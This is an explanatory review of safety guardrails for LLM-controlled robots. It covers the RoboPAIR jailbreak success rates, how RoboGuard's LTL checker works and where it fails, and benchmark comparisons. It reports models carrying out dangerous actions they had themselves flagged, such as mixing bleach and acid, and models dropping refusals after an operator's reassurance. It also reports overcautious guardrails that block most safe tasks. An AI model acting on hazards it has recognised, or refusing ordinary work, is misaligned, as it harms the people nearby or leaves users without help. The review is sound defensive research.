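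The example shows why a better filter on the words can't solve the problem. A filter that receives only the command "pour the water" has to give the same answer whether a mug or a hand is under the spout, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases, however much training it has had. A chatbot's filter estimates the harm of a request, but a robot needs something closer to an estimate of the harm an action would do in a particular situation.

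Barez overstates the contrast with chatbots when he calls chatbot safety "absolute". Chatbots need context too. For example, the lethal dose of a drug is routine information for a nurse but dangerous for someone who has just described suicidal thoughts. Most of a chatbot's context is in the conversation, while a robot has to get much of its context through cameras and other sensors, which can miss things.

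Kumar's emphasis in the 2026 release differs from Pappas's. He said that today's AI has guardrails "designed for pixels, not physics", and that these aren't enough when actions involve "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects". Irreversibility is a good reason to check an action before the robot takes it, because nobody can take back a spill of boiling water. Inertia and momentum are a weaker reason, since robotics has dealt with them for decades. *Open questions in physical AI safety* likewise describes existing methods as handling limits on force and collisions well, and treats deciding what is appropriate in context as the new problem.

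Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), roboticists from outside Kumar's group, don't think the two can be fully separated. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, they agree that context matters. In one of their examples, a robot can safely switch off a building's electricity only during scheduled maintenance. But they see physical safety and common-sense safety as the ends of a spectrum, and they treat hazards of context as only one kind of risk, alongside robots that act against people's values and people who misuse or attack robots.

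### Testing the argument

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is the closest test of the 2026 argument so far. Benjamin Alt gave six recent models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which a harmless instruction was dangerous to carry out because of the scene. One instruction was to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free space was a child's toy box. In the simplest version, a model answered a chat question about what a robot should do. In the most realistic, it controlled a simulated robot arm one action at a time. The information that revealed the danger was available in every version.

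Across all six models, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in the unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. This supports the claim that a model that behaves well in chat won't necessarily do so in a robot. But the whole increase came from the three models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. Alt suggests that the closed models' developers may train them on more than conversation, though the experiment can't confirm this. If he is right, the gap comes from a fault in how developers train some models and isn't inevitable when a model controls a robot.

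In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found a gap in closed models too. They gave seven of them five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models also controlled a real two-armed robot, and refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they directed its grippers. The seven models included both OpenAI models from Alt's test, so the two studies got different results for the same models. Neither study explains why. Their tasks, controls and scoring all differed, and with eleven tasks in one study and five in the other, a few unusual tasks could account for much of the difference.

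Both studies also complicate the idea that robots mainly need to understand context better. When the models in SayDo controlled a robot step by step, they flagged the danger before 55% of their unsafe actions. In one case, DeepSeek's model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway and mentioned the gas in its report. In these cases, the model had the context but gave it too little weight. Sun and colleagues saw more failures of understanding. In 174 trials on the real robot, models went along with the burner task without ever mentioning pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models mentioned these dangers in text.

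### What the authors propose

Penn's release lists three safeguards: written rules for the model, sometimes called a constitution; safety checks at several stages of the robot's software; and training data that shows when actions are safe or unsafe.

Written rules are the easiest defense to add but the weakest against a jailbreak, because the attacker is trying to fool the same model that has to follow them. They may help more with ordinary users. In SayDo, many models first refused a dangerous task, then did it when the operator offered simple reassurance. Alt proposes a rule that an operator must acknowledge the specific danger before overriding a refusal.

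The evidence more directly supports improving the training data, since models differ so much. But such training can also make robots less useful. The two OpenAI models in SayDo carried out few dangerous actions, but when they controlled the arm they also left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for robots that touch people, where safeguards reduced helpful as well as harmful actions. Sinha and colleagues also note that recording dangerous situations to collect this data may put people and robots at risk.

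The case for separate checks is the strongest of the three. If training fails, nothing inside the model will stop the action, as *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) also argues. RoboGuard, the guardrail that Kumar's group built after RoboPAIR, is one such check. Still, the general idea of layered safeguards wasn't new by April 2026. Pappas said that robotics hadn't seen the progress that chatbots had, but *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, had already described a system that reasons about safety before acting and has separate protection against collisions.

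Kumar's group has also shown what reasoning about context can look like in practice. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built a system called CORE, which gets only general guidance, such as to follow the social norms for pedestrians. A model that can interpret images looks at the camera view and writes rules for that scene, for example to stay on the floor and away from the area around a wet-floor sign. Other software finds the floor and the sign in the image and marks them on a grid of the ground. For each square of the grid, it estimates

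P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe),

where the two n's count how many observations marked that square as safe or unsafe. A square with 18 safe observations and 2 unsafe ones scores 0.9. The squares that score above a set threshold form the permitted area, and the controller changes the robot's intended movement as little as it can to keep the robot inside.

In tests, CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that didn't reason about context. Its design also suits the problem Alt found, because once the model has identified a danger, the planner has to treat it as a fixed limit and can't trade it off against other goals. CORE only deals with where a robot moves, though, so it wouldn't stop an arm from mixing chemicals. It also has to recognise a dangerous area before the robot enters it. If the model misses the danger, the controller will keep the robot within limits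 that include the dangerous area.

Barez wants some protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. He proposes zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, and a physical emergency brake. Pappas instead emphasises that robot safety "has to reason about context", but the two approaches cover different dangers. A fixed zone could keep a kettle away from someone's hand even if the model had misunderstood the scene, but it wouldn't help the robot recognise that the clear liquid in the next beaker is bleach.

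## How does the RoboGuard guardrail work, and how well?

RoboGuard checks the plans of an LLM-controlled robot and blocks unsafe ones before the robot moves. Kumar and four co-authors built it after RoboPAIR. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues first posted the paper describing it, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, in March 2025, and IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters accepted the paper in February 2026.

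In RoboGuard, an LLM writes exact rules and a logic checker applies them. An LLM can work out that a robot should stay out of a corridor because someone is standing there, while a logic checker can only apply rules that are already written out exactly. Clever wording can mislead the LLM but has no effect on the checker.

### From a general rule to a specific limit

The robot's designer first gives RoboGuard a few general rules and a list of the robot's functions. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas. While the robot is working, a second LLM receives these rules and the robot's world model, which is its current map of places, objects and people. This LLM reasons step by step about what each rule means in that scene and writes specific constraints. It never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't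 reach it directly.

The constraints are in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about sequences of events. Its basic statements here are single actions, such as goto(region_1). The symbol G means "always", F means "eventually", ! means "not" and -> means "if … then".

Suppose the map has two regions and the robot has seen a person in region 1. From the rule "do not harm humans", the second LLM writes

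G(!goto(region_1)),

or "never go to region 1". Meanwhile the planner, following the user's request, proposes to visit region 2 and then region 1.

The checker turns the constraint into a finite-state machine, which here needs only two states, "safe" and "violated". The machine starts in "safe" and processes the plan one action at a time. Going to region 2 leaves it in "safe", but going to region 1 moves it permanently to "violated". Because the plan ends in "violated", RoboGuard rejects it. A plan to visit only region 2 would pass unchanged.

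RoboGuard's published algorithm returns either the whole plan or the constraints. When the checker rejects a plan, it discards all of it, including the harmless first step, so finding a safe alternative is a separate job. This is cruder than two descriptions of RoboGuard suggest. Ravichandran and colleagues say that it follows the proposed plan as far as safety allows, and a survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), describes it as modifying unsafe plans minimally.

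Constraints can also deal with the order of events. In one published example, the second LLM wrote

G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1))),

to keep the robot from blocking an exit: if it goes to the doorway, it must eventually leave. But "eventually" sets no deadline, and the formula refers to the robot's actions rather than its position. Read literally, it would allow the robot to drive to the doorway and then report back to the user. Reporting is a different action from driving to the doorway, so the formula is satisfied, but the robot is still in the way.

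### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checker's output always satisfies the written constraints, whatever plan the first LLM proposes, but this guarantee covers only the second half of the system. If the second LLM doesn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon, the checker will pass a plan to find a hammer. The researchers say the guarantee depends on the constraints being right, and they trace RoboGuard's failures in their tests to missing or incorrect constraints.

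In an earlier system, described in *Plug in the Safety Chip* by Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), people wrote safety rules in English, an LLM translated them into LTL formulas, and experts verified the formulas. In a simulated home, the robot never broke a rule when experts had verified the formulas. Without that check, it followed the rules in 84% of runs on one set of tasks and 94% on another, even though nobody was trying to trick it.

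RoboGuard generates constraints without an expert checking them, so it can work in places nobody has described in advance. This makes it far more useful in an unfamiliar building, but translation errors that an expert would have caught can now reach the robot.

### The simulated tests

The team tested RoboGuard with SPINE, the group's own planner, and used GPT-4o for both planning and constraints. They chose seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including driving into a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. They ran 210 trials of each attack, using ten phrasings of each behaviour in three kinds of simulated environment.

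RoboGuard reduced the RoboPAIR attack's success rate from 92.3% of trials (about 194) to 2.3% (about 5). With RoboGuard, the robot also completed all the safe tasks, such as counting chairs or finding a lost computer.

In those trials the attacker knew nothing about the guardrail. When attackers could see RoboGuard's decisions, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 2.9% when they also knew the robot's map, 3.8% when they knew the constraints instead of the map, and 5.2%, or about 11 trials, when they knew everything. The paper's conclusion reports a rate under 3% "even in adversarial settings", which leaves out the two highest results. The difference between 5 successes and 11 could be chance, but a designer should plan for the higher figure because attackers may well learn how a widely used guardrail works.

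Much of the protection came from the second LLM's step-by-step reasoning. In a separate test in the office building, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with it and 12.8% without it. Making the model's output more random raised the rate to 25.7% without the reasoning, but made no difference when the model reasoned first. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might write better constraints.

The perfect score on safe tasks is less impressive, because none of the tasks in the main test required the robot to approach a person. In the published examples, RoboGuard forbids the robot from inspecting anyone or entering any region with a person in it, which would prevent it from bringing someone a drink.

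For a disaster-response scenario, the team replaced the three rules with two, one against obstructing first responders and one against entering hazardous areas. The robot could then carry out tasks such as triaging casualties, and RoboPAIR succeeded only 2.5% of the time. But the change dropped the rule against harming people, and the attacks in this test covered only blocked exits and hazardous areas. A useful rescue robot would need a rule that allows it to approach people but not to hurt them.

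### The real robot

The team also put RoboGuard on a real Jackal robot and tried five phrasings of each harmful behaviour. All 35 RoboPAIR attempts succeeded without the guardrail and none succeeded with it. The robot could still complete ten safe tasks. In one trial, the planner had instructions to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, the second LLM wrote a new constraint and the checker stopped the robot from approaching.

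RoboGuard could have a fairly high failure rate despite having no failures in 35 attempts. If it failed 8% of the time and the attempts were independent, about one experiment in 20 would still show no failures (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05). The attempts weren't independent, though, because they used five phrasings for each of seven behaviours, and phrasings of the same request will often succeed or fail together. If only the seven behaviours count as separate trials, even a 35% failure rate would produce no failures about as often (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

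RoboGuard's better result on the real robot may be due to chance, since at the simulated failure rate of 2.3%, 35 independent attempts would produce no failures about 44% of the time. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that the simulated scenes were harder.

### Limits

The RoboGuard paper names three limits. RoboGuard needs an accurate world model, and larger environments will give the second LLM more to reason about. LTL also doesn't suit dangers that depend on how the robot moves. For example, the command goto(region_2) is the same whether the robot travels slowly or at full speed.

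No test gave RoboGuard a false map, so the results don't show what happens when the robot mistakes a person for a coat stand. The robot could drive, look and report, but it had no arm. It also worked alone, and a constraint that is adequate for one robot may fail for the swarms Kumar is known for. If several robots took turns stopping in a doorway, each could satisfy the constraint by leaving, but the exit would stay blocked.

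### Independent tests

Two other groups tested RoboGuard in 2026, and both found it much less effective. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared six guardrails in a household simulator, using 300 unsafe instructions and five kinds of attack. With GPT-4o as the planner, 47.7% of attacks ended in the harmful outcome without a guardrail, and 23.9% with RoboGuard.

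They also report that RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of the unsafe episodes. This conflicts with the result for harm, because a guardrail that intervened in 18% of episodes could have prevented harm in at most 18%, yet harm fell by almost 24 percentage points. The benchmark may be recording no intervention in some cases where RoboGuard forced a new plan. The figure for harm is therefore more reliable, and it is still about ten times the failure rate in Penn's main test.

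Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Most of RoboGuard's published constraints forbid the robot from going to certain places or inspecting certain things, which suits a robot that only drives and looks. The household robot had 17 skills, and the dangers included fires, electric shocks and poisoning. These dangers often depend on what a robot does with an object after it arrives.

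Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, tested RoboGuard with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for controlling robots. On the set of scenes made for the benchmark, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31%. Against another attack, it made no difference on any of the six sets. The authors found that words such as "boiling" and "violently" could disappear when RoboGuard translated a request into a plan, so the checker received a plan that left out the danger.

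They describe their set-up as a best effort, because RoboGuard needs a map and their scenes were single images. One result suggests that their set-up differed from Penn's. The model accepted 89% to 98% of harmless requests on its own but 100% with RoboGuard, and a guardrail that only blocks plans shouldn't make a robot accept more requests. Their study is better evidence that RoboGuard is hard to transfer to other robots than of how well it works on the robot it was built for.

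### Other guardrails

The table gives the results from Wang and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, averaged over the five attacks.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No check | 41.9% | None |
| RoboSafe | An LLM writes checks for each action | 15.1% | 74.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | A trained classifier checks the request | 17.7% | 2.7% |
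| RoboGuard | An LLM writes constraints and a logic checker applies them to the plan | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| MADRA | Several LLMs debate the request | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules check each action | 31.6% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard, a fairly simple classifier, did better than RoboGuard on both measures. It was also much faster, while RoboGuard added about 7.6 seconds to a safe task in the tests with GPT-4o. When Llama Guard received the robot's camera image as well as the text, it missed 55% of attacks instead of 40%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary household scene obscured the warning signs in the text. Kumar and his co-authors are right that safety depends on context, but giving a guardrail more context doesn't necessarily make it safer.

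RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but with GPT-4o as the planner, it blocked 91% of safe requests and cut the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 65% to 11%. In *RoboSafe* (2025), its developers had reported 36.8% less risk than leading alternatives, with almost no loss of performance. Both groups used the same simulator and drew on the same collection of tasks, so the difference probably comes from how they set the system up.

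RoboSafe's design addresses a gap in RoboGuard's doorway rule. RoboSafe checks the robot's recent actions as well as the next one, and it can require an action by a deadline, such as turning a stove off within two steps of turning it on.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the rules in ordinary language. They used AI models to turn images and hospital injury reports into test questions, and generated the rules from the images. A model then judged whether an instruction broke the rules. With the best set of rules, its judgements matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, averaged over normal use and a test in which the model was instructed to treat good as bad.

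The rules helped much more in the reversed test, where they raised agreement from 33.6% to 80.9%, than in normal use, where they raised it from 83.6% to 87.7%. Written rules therefore seem most useful when something has corrupted the model's own judgement. The reversed test favoured the rules, though, because it included an instruction to follow them strictly, which an attacker wouldn't give.

The same team used a separate model to check seven dangerous driving commands from the RoboPAIR study. Several versions caught all seven, including one with no written constitution. But the test contained no safe commands, so a checker that refused everything would also have caught all seven. In a live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile.

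None of these methods calculates how far a moving robot might stray from its intended path. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* treats the safety of a robot's movements as separate from the safety of its decisions, and proposes guardrails for both. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, built one for movements. From recorded data, it calculates the set Rₖ of all the states the robot could be in at each step k, allowing for errors in its motion. A plan is safe if none of these sets overlaps an obstacle:

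Rₖ ∩ X_obs = ∅ for every k,

where X_obs is the space that obstacles occupy. For example, a robot might aim to stop after 1 metre but actually stop anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. If there is a wall at 1.1 metres, the plan fails, even though the intended stopping point is clear.

The software then adjusts the speed or steering. If it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot goes back to its previous safe plan, which ends with a stop. The robot therefore always has a safe plan, and Hafez and colleagues prove that it will never hit an obstacle if their assumptions hold. They report no collisions in tests with a simulated robot and a small real car.

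The proof assumes that the robot senses every obstacle instantly and that the obstacles don't move, so it doesn't cover a person who steps into the robot's path. The method also doesn't account for what a place or an object is for, so it could stop a robot from hitting a wall but would let it park in front of a fire exit.
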